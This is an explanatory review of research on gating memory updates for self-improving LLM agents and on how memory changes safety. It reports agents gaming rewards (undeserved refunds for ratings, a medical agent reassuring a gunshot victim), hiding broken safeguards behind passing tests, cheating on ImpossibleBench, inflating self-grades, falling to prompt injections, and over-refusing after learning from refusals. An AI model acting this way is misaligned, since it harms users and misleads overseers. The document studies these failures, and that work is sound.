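Tracing a regression back to a single note takes many attempts, and by then customers have already received wrong answers. An acceptance gate tests each proposed update before it takes effect, comparing it with the current memory and accepting it only if the results satisfy a fixed rule. How much this protects an agent depends on the rule, the test tasks and who grades the answers.

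### Accepting any rise in the average

SkillOpt is a method for improving the written skill document that an agent works from. Its gate runs each edited document on a fixed set of validation tasks and keeps the edit if the average score rises. If *J*(*S*) is the share of validation tasks the agent solves with document *S*, the gate accepts *S*′ when

*J*(*S*′) > *J*(*S*)

In the shop's test of 100 enquiries, the agent solved 70 with the old memory and 73 with the new one. This rule would accept the new memory, even though the agent failed six enquiries it had solved with the old one.

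Wang and colleagues, who designed SAGE to replace this gate, ran SkillOpt with four models on five benchmarks and measured the share of solved tasks that the accepted edits broke. With DeepSeek-V4, that share ranged from 2.5% on ALFWorld's household tasks to 42.8% on OfficeQA, which asks questions about documents. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it ranged from 2.4% to 45.6%.

Some of these losses are probably due to chance, and the study did not rerun an unchanged agent for comparison. On WebArena, an unchanged agent seems to lose about 13% of its solved tasks between two runs, a larger share than SkillOpt's edits broke on ALFWorld or on the trivia questions of SearchQA. The loss rates were highest on OfficeQA and the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, where DeepSeek-V4 solved only about a third of the questions, so lucky successes probably made up more of its solved tasks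 there.

### SAGE's rule, step by step

SAGE runs the current document and the edited one on the same validation tasks. It then decides as follows:

1. Count the edited document's wins *w* and losses *ℓ*, and the number *n* of tasks that the current document solves.
2. Check that *w* − *λℓ* is above zero. The penalty *λ* is at least 1, and with *λ* = 2 each loss cancels two wins.
3. Check that chance is an unlikely explanation for the wins, using an exact test at level *α*.
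4. Check that the edit breaks no more than a share *τ* of the solved tasks, so *ℓ*/*n* ≤ *τ*.

If any check fails, SAGE keeps the current document.

The exact test in step 3 extends the McNemar test from earlier to unequal weights. If a loss counts *λ* times as much as a win, an edit breaks even when wins make up a share *q* = *λ*/(1 + *λ*) of the discordant pairs. With *m* = *w* + *ℓ* discordant pairs, the p-value is the chance of at least *w* wins for an edit that only breaks even:

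p-value = Σ C(*m*, *k*) *qᵏ*(1 − *q*)^(*m*−*k*), for *k* from *w* to *m*

The sum has to include the probability of exactly *w* wins. If it included only outcomes with more than *w* wins, a single win with no losses would have a p-value of zero and pass at any significance threshold.

With equal weights, *q* is 1/2. An edit with no losses then needs five wins to pass at the 5% level, because (1/2)⁵ is 0.031 and (1/2)⁴ is 0.063. If a loss counts double, *q* is 2/3 and the edit needs eight wins, because (2/3)⁸ is 0.039 and (2/3)⁷ is 0.059. An edit with one loss needs seven wins with equal weights and twelve if losses count double.

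The shop's update had nine wins and six losses. With equal weights, it passes step 2 but fails step 3, with a p-value of 0.30. With *λ* = 2, it fails step 2 because 9 − 2 × 6 = −3, which is negative. Setting *λ*, *α* and *τ* to 1 switches off the extra checks and leaves SkillOpt's rule. From the same starting document, SAGE can therefore accept only edits that SkillOpt would also accept.

SAGE had a lower regression rate than SkillOpt in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same rate in the other. On LiveMath, OfficeQA and a spreadsheet benchmark, its accepted edits caused no regressions with any of the four models. Its final scores were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the exact test for the other 2.5.

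The regression rates of zero are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper defines the regression rate as the same quantity that step 4 caps. If Wang and colleagues measured it on the validation tasks, the gate had already removed the edits that did badly on this measure, including those that did badly only by chance. The final scores are better evidence, because the learning process never used the test tasks, and chance alone would rarely favour one method 20 times out of 20. But the paper reports only one score per combination and doesn't give the values of *λ*, *α* and *τ*. Wang and colleagues also tuned those settings on held-out data, an advantage that SkillOpt's simpler gate didn't have.

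The test also needs a clear pass or fail for each task, so it can't use partial scores or give a large improvement on a task more weight than a small one.

### Comparing against a fresh run

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) allows for chance failures by retesting the current memory whenever it tests an update. Its agents look up patients, order medication and write entries in simulated electronic health records. Their memory is a small library of skills. After each batch of 48 training episodes, a model proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill.

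The gate tests every proposal on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. In the fresh run, the current library solves *F*₀ of the formerly failed tasks and fails *R*₀ of the formerly passed ones. An edited library with counts *F* and *R* passes if

(*F* − *F*₀) − (*R* − *R*₀) > 0 and *R* ≤ *R*₀

The second condition is a fixed regression budget. If the agent fails two of the previously passed tasks with the current library and three with the edited one, the gate rejects the edit no matter how many other tasks it fixes.

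On MedAgentBench, a set of health-record tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 40.6% of the test tasks without skills and 88.8% with GRASP, averaged over five learning runs. When Moll and colleagues removed the gate and applied every edit, it solved 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one. The extra computing doesn't explain the difference, because two versions that ran all the tests but ignored the results when choosing an edit solved 67% to 71%. With only the regression budget removed, the model solved 81.8%, so most of the benefit came from the first condition.

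The results reported for these experiments show overall success, but not how many solved tasks the edits broke. Apart from using a fresh run, the gate also doesn't allow for chance. If results varied as much as in Ye and colleagues' WebArena runs, and every inconsistent task had a 50% chance of success on each run, an edit that changed nothing would pass about 37% of the time. In batches of four such edits, at least one would pass about two thirds of the time. Without limits on its library, GRASP might therefore fill up with useless skills, but it caps the library's size and allows removals.

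### Separate limits for each kind of task

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) call their gate Orthogonal Regression Control. Their agent repairs short programs from nine families, with problems such as boundary conditions or list order. In each of 12 rounds, the agent works on one family, and then a model proposes a new skill of at most 360 characters.

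The gate compares the old and new skills on four tasks from the current round and four from each earlier round. Every task has three types of test: public examples that the agent has seen, private tests that it hasn't, and checks on how outputs should relate to each other. For each round and type of test, the gate calculates the change in the pass rate and bootstraps a 95% lower bound on that change. The lower bound must be above zero for the current round's private tests and at least −2 points everywhere else.

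With four tasks per round, this is very strict. The private tests can pass only if at least three of the four tasks improve. If only two do, one bootstrap sample in 16 contains neither of them, so the lower bound is zero. A single failed test on an earlier task also blocks an update, unless other tasks from that round improve.

Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, use a simpler floor. They work at the Canadian bank BMO, where agents audit the documents in mortgage applications. The cases fall into three categories: routine cases, cases in which an agent had stated things that weren't in the documents, and unusual cases that the bank's policies don't cover. A proposed set of skills passes if its score in every category *c* satisfies

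*P*′(*c*) ≥ 0.95 × *P*₀(*c*)

where *P*₀(*c*) is the score at the start of the maintenance run.

ESCROW also keeps a growing pool of cases that earlier runs solved. Every test includes a sample from this pool, so a proposal that undoes an old repair can fail the test.

In one ESCROW run, the floor rejected four of nine proposals. All four looked better than an existing version on overall accuracy and cost, but each had lost too much in one category. It's unclear whether these rejections improved the final result. The agent scored 76.2% on separate test cases with the floor and 74.3% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

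By default, Tang and colleagues' gate accepts an update only if it raises scores by at least 3 points on the transfer cases, fails no more than 5% of the overgeneralisation cases and lowers the average score on solved tasks by no more than 1 point. With 16 overgeneralisation cases, a single failure is 6.25%, which exceeds the limit. If the update helps on transfer cases and its failures have something in common, a model narrows the update's conditions once and the gate tests it again.

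| Gate | What it tests | What counts as a loss | What happens on weak evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | Average score on validation tasks | Nothing, if the average rises | Accepts any rise | One pass through the validation tasks per edit |
| SAGE | Old and new versions on the same validation tasks | Any solved task that the new version fails, with a penalty and a cap | Keeps the old version | Same budget as SkillOpt in its tests |
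| GRASP | Up to 36 earlier tasks, half failed and half passed | More failures on passed tasks than in a fresh run of the current library | Accepts a net gain of one task | 411 test calls per batch of 48 episodes |
| Orthogonal Regression Control | Four tasks from the current round and each earlier one | A lower bound below −2 points for any round and type of test | Keeps the old version | Grows each round, to 96 program repairs in round 12 |
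| ESCROW | Current cases and a sample of solved ones | A category score more than 5% below the start of the run | Accepts if the measured score is above the floor | Several attempts at every case for each proposal |
| Tang and colleagues' gate | Transfer, overgeneralisation and solved cases | In practice, any overgeneralisation failure | Narrows the update once or rejects it | 40 cases with and without each update |

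Comparing the final scores of these methods would say little about their gates, since they used different models, tasks and ways of proposing updates.

### Harm outside the tested tasks

Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that a strict gate can accept a harmful update. In all eight learning runs, their gate accepted the first proposed skill and rejected every later proposal. The agent then used that first skill for all nine task families. In six of the eight runs, its score on a hidden set of tasks from all the families fell.

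The skill came from boundary problems and improved scores on those by 39.8 points on average. But it lowered scores on problems with missing values by 46.1 points and on rotation problems by 23.4. When the gate tested the skill, there were no earlier rounds to check against. The gate followed its rule correctly, but the test didn't include the problem families where the skill lowered scores.

Cheng and colleagues then limited each skill to the family it came from and left everything else unchanged, including the programs the agent had written. With this change, none of the eight updates lowered the hidden score. The average over the run rose from 71.3% to 81.6%, compared with 77.5% for an agent that never updated its memory.

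In a larger experiment with 27 learning runs in different task orders, 6 of 12 accepted updates did harm when the agent used them on all task families. When it used each skill only within its own family, none of 63 accepted updates did. This is mostly because a skill that the agent never sees on other families can't lower their scores. The result also depends on knowing which family a task belongs to. When a program had to guess the family, 14 of 46 accepted updates lowered performance on a family other than the one they came from.

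DeepSeek V4 Flash also did worse with GRASP's gated library on a second benchmark's unfamiliar types of task, solving 67.0% of tasks compared with 83.6% without skills. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Moll and colleagues also added their gate to five other memory methods. It raised all five scores on familiar types of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none on unfamiliar types.

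If the shop can't test a note on telephone orders, it can limit the note to web orders, provided the agent can reliably tell the two apart.

### Small groups and reused tasks

Setting a separate limit for each task category leaves few test cases per limit. ESCROW's comparison of tolerances used 40 cases, or about 13 per category. If each case simply passes or fails, losing one lowers the category's score by at least 7.7%, so a 5% tolerance and a zero tolerance would reject the same proposals. Yet the run with a 5% tolerance scored 76.2%, and the run with zero tolerance scored 74.8%. Shu and colleagues conclude that 5% works better, but the difference may only be variation between runs.

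Tang and colleagues' statistical guarantee covers only a stricter version of their gate, not the default one. The stricter version uses confidence bounds instead of measured averages and needs new test cases for each final decision. Showing that an update's failure rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a failure, by the simple formula for such tests. Testing all 380 updates from one of their runs this way would need more than 22,000 new overgeneralisation cases. The default gate's reported results don't quite fit its stated settings. Accepted updates failed an average of 1.28% of overgeneralisation cases, but an update tested on only 16 has to pass all of them, so some updates must have faced larger tests.

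Reusing the same tasks takes less work than collecting new ones, but it makes the check less reliable over time. SAGE's test limits the error only for a single comparison, so if each useless edit has a 3% chance of passing, about three in every 100 useless edits will be accepted. If the model that proposes the edits also sees which validation tasks failed, it may write notes that help on those tasks but few others.

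GRASP reduces this problem by testing each edit on tasks outside the batch that led to it, although it reuses the same training tasks in each of five passes. Its main result shows little sign of overfitting, since gpt-oss-120b scored 86.0% on validation tasks and 88.8% on test tasks. The shop could rotate its test enquiries and reserve another set for occasional checks of the whole memory.

### Small losses over many updates

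ESCROW's fixed reference score stops losses from adding up within one maintenance run, but the next run starts from a new reference. A category that lost 5% in each of four runs would keep only 81% of its original score.

Shu and colleagues tested their pool on real cases from four successive 15-day periods, using 210 cases from each. The agent's score on all the cases so far fell from 85.7% to 70% without the pool, but stayed near 84% with it. The final gap was 13.8 points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 18), so remembering old cases clearly helped. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gate, because the researchers also gave the pool's cases to the model that rewrote the skills. On new cases, the advantage was only 3.3 points and could be due to chance.

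ESCROW measures success with pass@3, which can also hide a loss. If the chance of success on each attempt fell from 90% to 65%, pass@3 would fall only from 99.9% to 95.7%, which is within the tolerance, but a customer who gets one answer would get a wrong one 35% of the time instead of 10%.

Ungated memory updates do not always cause collapse. Yu and colleagues found that Recuris remained stable both with and without its gate over the rounds they tested. But Recuris makes few updates and limits each edit to the part of the memory that seems to have caused a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, damage often became clear only after dozens or hundreds of rewrites.

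### Refusing useful updates

A gate can prevent every regression by rejecting every update, so the improvements it rejects matter as much as the regressions it accepts. Suppose the old and new memories give different results on 15 of the shop's 100 enquiries. With equal weights and a 5% threshold, SAGE's test accepts the new memory only if it wins at least 12 of those 15. A new memory that wins two thirds of them on average, a gain of 5 points, would reach 12 wins only 21% of the time, so the shop would reject about four out of five such improvements.

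Cheng and colleagues compared a strict gate, Orthogonal Regression Control, with looser alternatives. In the 27 learning runs with skills limited to their own families, the strict gate accepted 63 of 324 updates, none of which lowered the next hidden score. A looser gate, which checked only whether average results on the public tests had improved without falling on earlier families, accepted 287, of which 11 lowered the next hidden score. Yet the agent's final score was 95.3% under the looser gate and 86.2% under the strict one. Accepting every well-formed proposal also led to a higher final score than the strict gate, despite 24 harmful updates.

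The strict gate rejected the new version in all 17 cases where the agent returned to a family that already had a skill, so it never replaced a skill with a better one. A rule that used only the private tests would have accepted and rejected the same updates, so checking earlier families and the other types of test made no difference to the gate's decisions.

When the agent used each skill for every family, the result reversed, and the looser gates had lower average scores over the run than the strict one. A mistake that affects only one family does little harm, and the next update may correct it, whereas a mistake in a shared memory affects all the agent's work at once. The shop could therefore accept a note about one supplier on fairly weak evidence but require stronger evidence for a note that the agent reads on every enquiry.

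### Who grades the test?

All these gates require a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. In a benchmark, a program can compare the agent's answer with the correct one or run the agent's code. In real use, there may be no correct answer to compare with, so developers often use a language model to judge success, sometimes the same model that did the task.

In Cheng and colleagues' first eight runs, a self-judging gate relied on the agent's own estimate of whether its repaired programs were correct. Of the 27 updates this gate accepted, 14 lowered the hidden score. Accepting every well-formed proposal led to 96 updates, of which 50 were harmful. Both shares are 52%, so the agent's judgement rejected many updates without making the accepted ones more likely to be safe. The looser gate based on public tests did little better in these runs, with 31 harmful updates out of 63 (49%), because all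 these versions used every skill for every family.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answered factual questions, graded their own answers and stored both. When the researchers compared the grades with the correct answers, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 had marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. They call this reward inflation, because the agent uses the stored grade as a reward when deciding which memories to trust.

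They then tried to correct Claude's grades with second opinions. The table gives the correlation between the stored grades and the truth, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Second opinion | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.27 |
| A check against retrieved evidence | 0.81 |
| The correct answers | 0.97 |

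A stronger model helped a little, and a panel of models helped less than its best member did alone. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Checking against retrieved evidence worked far better, although on factual questions this is close to looking up the answer.

Asadolahi and colleagues attribute this to the judges sharing the first model's blind spots. However, their main measure overstates the shared error because it subtracts the true grade from both judges' grades before correlating them, which creates a correlation by itself. If two judges graded by tossing separate coins, and half the answers were right, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. The corrected grades in the table don't have this flaw, and they support the conclusion that a judge needs information the agent didn't have.

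### When wrong memories lead to more wrong answers

Self-graded mistakes can multiply if the agent later uses them as examples. Let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and suppose the agent's error rate rises with it: *e* = *e*₀ + *κp*. The agent marks a share *ℓ* of its wrong answers and a share *s* of its right ones as correct. Among the newly trusted memories, the share of wrong ones is then

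*q* = *eℓ* / [*eℓ* + (1 − *e*)*s*]

The memory settles where *q* equals *p*. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated these quantities with an agent that wrote database queries for the BIRD benchmark. The agent accepted 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones as correct. With *e*₀ = 0.32 and *κ* = 0.38, the formula predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, close to the observed 42%. Without feedback from memory to errors, the formula predicts 28%.

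The estimate of *κ* probably includes more than the harm done by bad memories. The agent retrieved similar past questions, so when a question involved a confusing database, it would tend to retrieve others that it also got wrong. The researchers found the same pattern within each level of difficulty, but those levels may not capture everything that makes two similar questions hard.

A direct comparison on 1,534 BIRD questions is more convincing. The agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory, so the memory helped slightly despite its errors. In a third version, simple checks lowered a memory's grade, without changing its text, if its query crashed, timed out, gave different results when repeated, returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or searched for a name that didn't appear in the question. Accuracy rose to 56.9%, averaged over two runs.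 Its accuracy was higher than with self-grading by 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

These checks miss many wrong answers, but they don't have to catch them all. Let *g* be the average benefit of distrusting a wrong memory and *h* the average cost of distrusting a good one. If a share *r* of the flagged memories is really wrong, distrusting them helps when

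*r* > *h*/(*g* + *h*)

If a wrong flag does as much harm as a right one does good, more than half of the flags must be right for the check to help. In the BIRD experiment, about 90% were right. The shop could apply a similar check to its telephone orders. If the agent tells a customer he has no order but the order system contains one under his name, the shop should not let the agent count that attempt as a success, however confident the agent was.

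## Must safety tests be repeated when memory changes?

The gates described so far check whether an agent still completes its tasks. A memory update can also change how the agent handles requests it should refuse or at least question. For example, a stranger might ask the shop's agent to redirect somebody else's parcel, and the agent should find out who is asking before acting.

A safety test consists of many such requests. If *u*(*W*, *H*, *M*, *z*) is the chance that the agent behaves unsafely on request *z*, then the attack success rate over *K* test requests estimates

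*A*(*M*) = (1/*K*) Σ *u*(*W*, *H*, *M*, *z*ⱼ)

This rate depends on the memory *M*, just as task success does. If a developer tests the agent's safety before it has any notes, the test doesn't cover the full memory it will have when customers use it.

Memory can make an agent less safe even if every stored episode was harmless. Suppose the shop's agent handles 50 genuine address changes, and some of the customers complain about its security questions. It writes the note "When a customer asks for a new address, change it immediately." The note would have worked for all 50 customers, but with it in the context, the agent also redirects the parcel for the stranger. Memory methods tend to produce notes like this because they extract steps from completed tasks. If an agent has only had harmless tasks, its successes contain no examples of when to refuse.

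*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes several such cases. After a user asked to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agents later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. After a legitimate repair to a software test, agents used passing tests to hide broken safeguards. The researchers designed these scenarios to look for harmful effects, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

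### Early evidence from 2025

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of misevolution, its term for harmful behaviour that results from an agent's attempts to improve itself. The models tested are now old, so the kinds of failure found are more informative than the exact rates.

In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B learned from 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds. It then received 160 requests to write malicious software. It refused 99.4% of them without memory, but only 54.4% with its new notes. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, the remaining 25% of responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

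The drop is far too large to be chance, but the notes may not be the only cause. Unlike the original prompt, the one used after learning also encouraged the agent to apply earlier strategies to the current task. Testing the agent with that encouragement but no notes would have shown how much the wording contributed. The wording clearly matters to some extent, because refusals rose to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1% when the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

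Shao and colleagues also studied what happens when an agent learns from customers' ratings. Customers like refunds, so an agent may learn to give them to get high ratings, even when the shop doesn't owe the money. The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking and tested for it in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

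Leading models behaved unsafely in more than 60% of these cases, and none did so without memory. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves, with three successes and three failures in each case. In the customer-service version, the prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often agents build biased memories on their own.

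In a smaller experiment, the agent did build its own memory. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The result of a safety test at round 50 would have been out of date by round 60.

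This was a single run, and each test had only ten requests, so one request changes the rate by 10 points. The researchers don't report deleting the refund episode to see whether the agent recovered, so the evidence that the episode caused the collapse is circumstantial. The ratings may also have been unusually likely to reward bad behavior. The only evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix, written for a sales conversation, tells the evaluator to give a high score only if the agent lies about the product.

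### Testing safety while the agent learns

The best evidence on harmless experience comes from an April 2026 study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They tested seven models with Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, either on WebArena's websites or in a simulated household, and then faced separate sets of harmful requests. With workflows prepared in advance, the attack success rates changed as follows:

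| Model | Browser requests (100) | Other web requests (657) | Household requests (269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
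| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose, by an average of 12 percentage points on the browser requests, 3 on the other web requests and 8 on the household requests. The paper also reports relative increases, which look larger. For example, it lists Claude's six-point rise on the browser requests as 35.3%.

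With ReasoningBank, the agents added notes as they worked. The researchers repeated the safety tests every 20 household tasks and every 10 web tasks. The rates of unsafe behavior rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. A tester who waits until the end of a long learning run could therefore miss most of the period when the agent was becoming less safe.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a longer period by letting Qwen3-32B learn from more than 800 web tasks. Its attack success rate on the 657 web requests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. They conclude that safety keeps getting worse, but this was one run of one model, and a three-point rise is only about 20 requests. Workflows had already raised the same model's rate to 54.2% on this test. The long run supports the claim that lost safety doesn't return by itself more strongly than the claim that the loss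 keeps growing.

GPT-4o also became less safe as it retrieved more notes, even though each note was harmless. In the household, agents that retrieved seven or nine notes did worse than those that retrieved one or three. The shop should therefore repeat its safety tests if it changes how many notes its agent retrieves, even when the notes themselves stay the same.

### Are the notes really to blame?

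Notes make the prompt longer, which could itself weaken an agent's attention to its safety instructions. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate on the browser requests was 41.2% without notes, 53.4% with ReasoningBank notes, and 42.6% with the longer instructions. On the household requests, the averages were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%.

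Length alone therefore explains little of the rise. The comparison may still overstate the effect of the notes, because the expanded instructions added clarifications and constraints that could have made the agents more careful. Notes from unrelated tasks would have been a more neutral replacement.

To find out how the notes did harm, three annotators examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without notes and unsafely with them. They sorted the cases by main cause:

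- The note described an action that is only dangerous in some situations, such as lighting something.
- The note described a general routine, such as opening a container and putting something in it, and the agent applied it where it should have refused.
- The note helped the agent produce its answer in the required format, which it had previously failed to do.

In the format cases, the agent without the notes may have tried to carry out a harmful request and failed, rather than been more cautious. These cases made up at most 17% of the changes on the browser requests, but between 18% and 39% on the household requests. Part of the measured loss of safety was therefore a gain in competence. This is still dangerous, because the harmful action now succeeds, but the remedy is different. A safety test should count refusals, failed attempts and completed harmful actions separately.

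The annotators' percentages can also be used to estimate the role of chance. For GPT-4o on the browser requests, they are consistent with 20 changes from safe to unsafe, but the number of unsafe results rose by only 14, so about six requests must have changed from unsafe to safe. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.005. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the percentages are consistent with 11 changes to unsafe and 6 to safe, which gives a p-value of 0.17. The result for Claude is weak on its own, and the study doesn't report a control in which the same tests were rerun with nothing changed. The overall finding is still convincing because the unsafe rates rose for every model on every test.

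### When the later tests are harder

An agent may also seem to become less safe because the requests get harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents on a stream of emails and found that unsafe behaviour increased over time both with and without memory, because of the emails themselves. If the researchers had tested only agents with memory, they could have blamed the memory for this increase.

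The same problem affects *MemEvoBench*, a benchmark by Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026). It has 108 cases in which users ask for advice on topics such as health or money, and 83 workflow cases in which agents use tools such as email. Each case has three rounds, and the harness saves the agent's answer to memory after each one. Claude Opus 4.5, not the agents, wrote the initial memories, mixing correct and misleading entries. GPT-5.2 and human annotators checked the advice entries.

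Xie and colleagues also ran some models without memory. The table gives attack success rates for the three rounds.

| Model and type of case | Without memory | With misleading memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, advice | 50.5%, 71.7%, 66.7% | 85.2%, 91.7%, 89.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, advice | 42.6%, 61.1%, 64.8% | 84.2%, 80.5%, 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, advice | 27.3%, 32.3%, 21.2% | 67.0%, 55.0%, 55.0% |
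| Qwen3-32B, workflow | 78.3%, 83.1%, 89.2% | 77.1%, 86.9%, 89.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, workflow | 77.1%, 84.3%, 88.0% | 78.3%, 80.7%, 84.3% |

The misleading memory raised attack success by 15 to 42 points in the advice cases but made almost no difference in the workflow cases. The paper reports the workflow result in its tables but doesn't discuss it. Agents in the workflow cases already behaved unsafely about 80% of the time without memory, so the danger came mostly from something else, perhaps the misleading tool results that those cases also contain.

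Qwen3-32B's rate in the workflow cases rose from 78.3% to 89.2% even without memory, when nothing carries over between rounds. The later requests must therefore be harder, so the similar rise with memory isn't evidence that the agent was drifting.

Comparing different memories on the same round is more informative. In one version of the benchmark, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. On the third round of advice questions, the nine models averaged 75.2% without this feedback and 85.5% with it. The questions were the same, so the feedback probably made the agents less safe.

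### Do newer models resist bad memories?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), version 1.5 of a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published in February 2026, repeated the tests of reward hacking with 11 newer models. The report describes the agents as filling their own memories, but the tests again used 40 cases with designed experiences, ten for each field. (The first author is not the Liu of *StreamMemBench*.)

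In customer service, ten of the eleven models behaved unsafely in at least nine of the ten cases with the biased memory, and in at most one without it. GPT-5.2 went from zero unsafe cases to ten. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved safely in all 40 cases. The effect was smaller in finance, where the models behaved unsafely in 0% to 60% of cases.

The sales cases are harder to interpret. Without memory, the same ten models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of them, and adding the memory raised that rate by 20 to 60 percentage points. Shao and colleagues, however, reported no unsafe behaviour without memory in any field. Either the newer models are worse at this task, or the cases or the grading changed.

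Memory may still affect Claude's safety, despite its perfect result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harmless workflows made attacks on the same model more successful on all three tests. *The Memory Trap* also reports that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Most of the paper's tests used that one family of models, so they can't show whether other developers' stronger models do the same.

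But experience doesn't always make agents less safe. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues connected agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours and let them edit the file containing their basic instructions. The researchers then tested four models against 30 prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in material the agent reads. The injections succeeded in 35 of 120 attempts with the initial file, and in 24 with a file that one of the agents had edited.

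All four models did slightly or substantially better with the edited file. The researchers attribute this to the many posts about security that the agents had read on the network. But this was only one file, and three of the models were using another model's edits. The result suggests that the effect depends on what the agent reads, so the shop can't assume that a new memory will be safer or less safe than the old one.

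Most of these experiments used simulations and had a language model grade the answers. Xie and colleagues checked their grader against human labels for 50 responses and report 96.2% accuracy. That exact figure is impossible if each response was marked simply right or wrong, but it suggests about two mistakes. An error rate that low can't explain the large differences in the advice and customer-service cases. It could matter for the rises of two or three points on Zhao and colleagues' web requests, if the grader made different mistakes when the agent used notes.

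### Too many refusals

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and learning from refusals can push an agent in this direction. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience of four models. When the added experience showed the agent carrying out the harmful tasks, attack success kept rising. When it included refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

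The lost tasks are ordinary regressions. An additional refusal can be an improvement or a regression, depending on the request. The shop's agent becomes safer if it stops redirecting parcels for strangers, but it gets worse at its job if it also stops changing addresses for verified customers.

The shop can test for both by writing its safety cases in pairs. In one case, a stranger asks to change the delivery address. In the other, a customer who has confirmed her identity makes the same request in the same words. The memory should pass only if the agent behaves correctly in both cases. The shop also needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

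A general warning in the prompt doesn't replace these tests. Liu and colleagues tried prompts meant to counter the biased memories, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.2's unsafe behaviour fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. With the warning, unsafe behaviour in sales rose for two other models, each by two cases out of ten. Adding a warning changes the harness, so the warning needs testing along with the memory.

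### When to repeat the tests

Shao and colleagues' checklist for deploying such agents calls for a safety test of every change an agent makes to itself before the change takes effect. It also advises developers to keep a version they have found to be safe, so they can return to it. The shop should therefore test the weekend's memory snapshot before Monday by running the agent on the same requests with the old and new snapshots. Writing to memory should be switched off during the test so that the agent doesn't store harmful actions or refusals from it.

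Small rises in unsafe behaviour take many requests to detect. Claude's browser results imply that about 17% of requests had different outcomes with and without ReasoningBank notes. At that rate, by the earlier sample-size formula, a test would need about 290 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point rise, almost three times as many as the browser test contained. If the shop runs 100 requests and sees no unsafe behaviour, the true rate could still be 3%.

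The shop can save some work by first checking which notes the harness retrieves for each test request. If the agent receives identical text with the old and new memory, the update can't have changed its behaviour, so the shop doesn't need to repeat that request. This only works if the harness retrieves notes once, at the start. If it searches the memory again during a task, the shop has to run the whole task to find out what text the agent receives.

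Testing only the updates that look dangerous is riskier. The notes in Zhao and colleagues' study came from harmless tasks, and a person reading a routine for opening a cupboard would have little reason to suspect it. The shop can reasonably run a short set of its most important safety cases after every update and the full set less often. But if the agent also writes notes during the week, a weekend test covers only the memory the agent starts with on Monday morning. The shop could hold back new notes until the next test, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

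The same limits apply to the safety results that developers and government institutes publish for a model. These results cover an agent with a filled memory only if the testers included one and described how they filled it. The Shanghai report, a general risk assessment, does include memory, but researchers designed the experiences in its 40 cases. A business whose agent has written its own notes for six months can't infer that agent's safety from either kind of result and has to test its own snapshot.

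## How should an agent be checked once it is in use?

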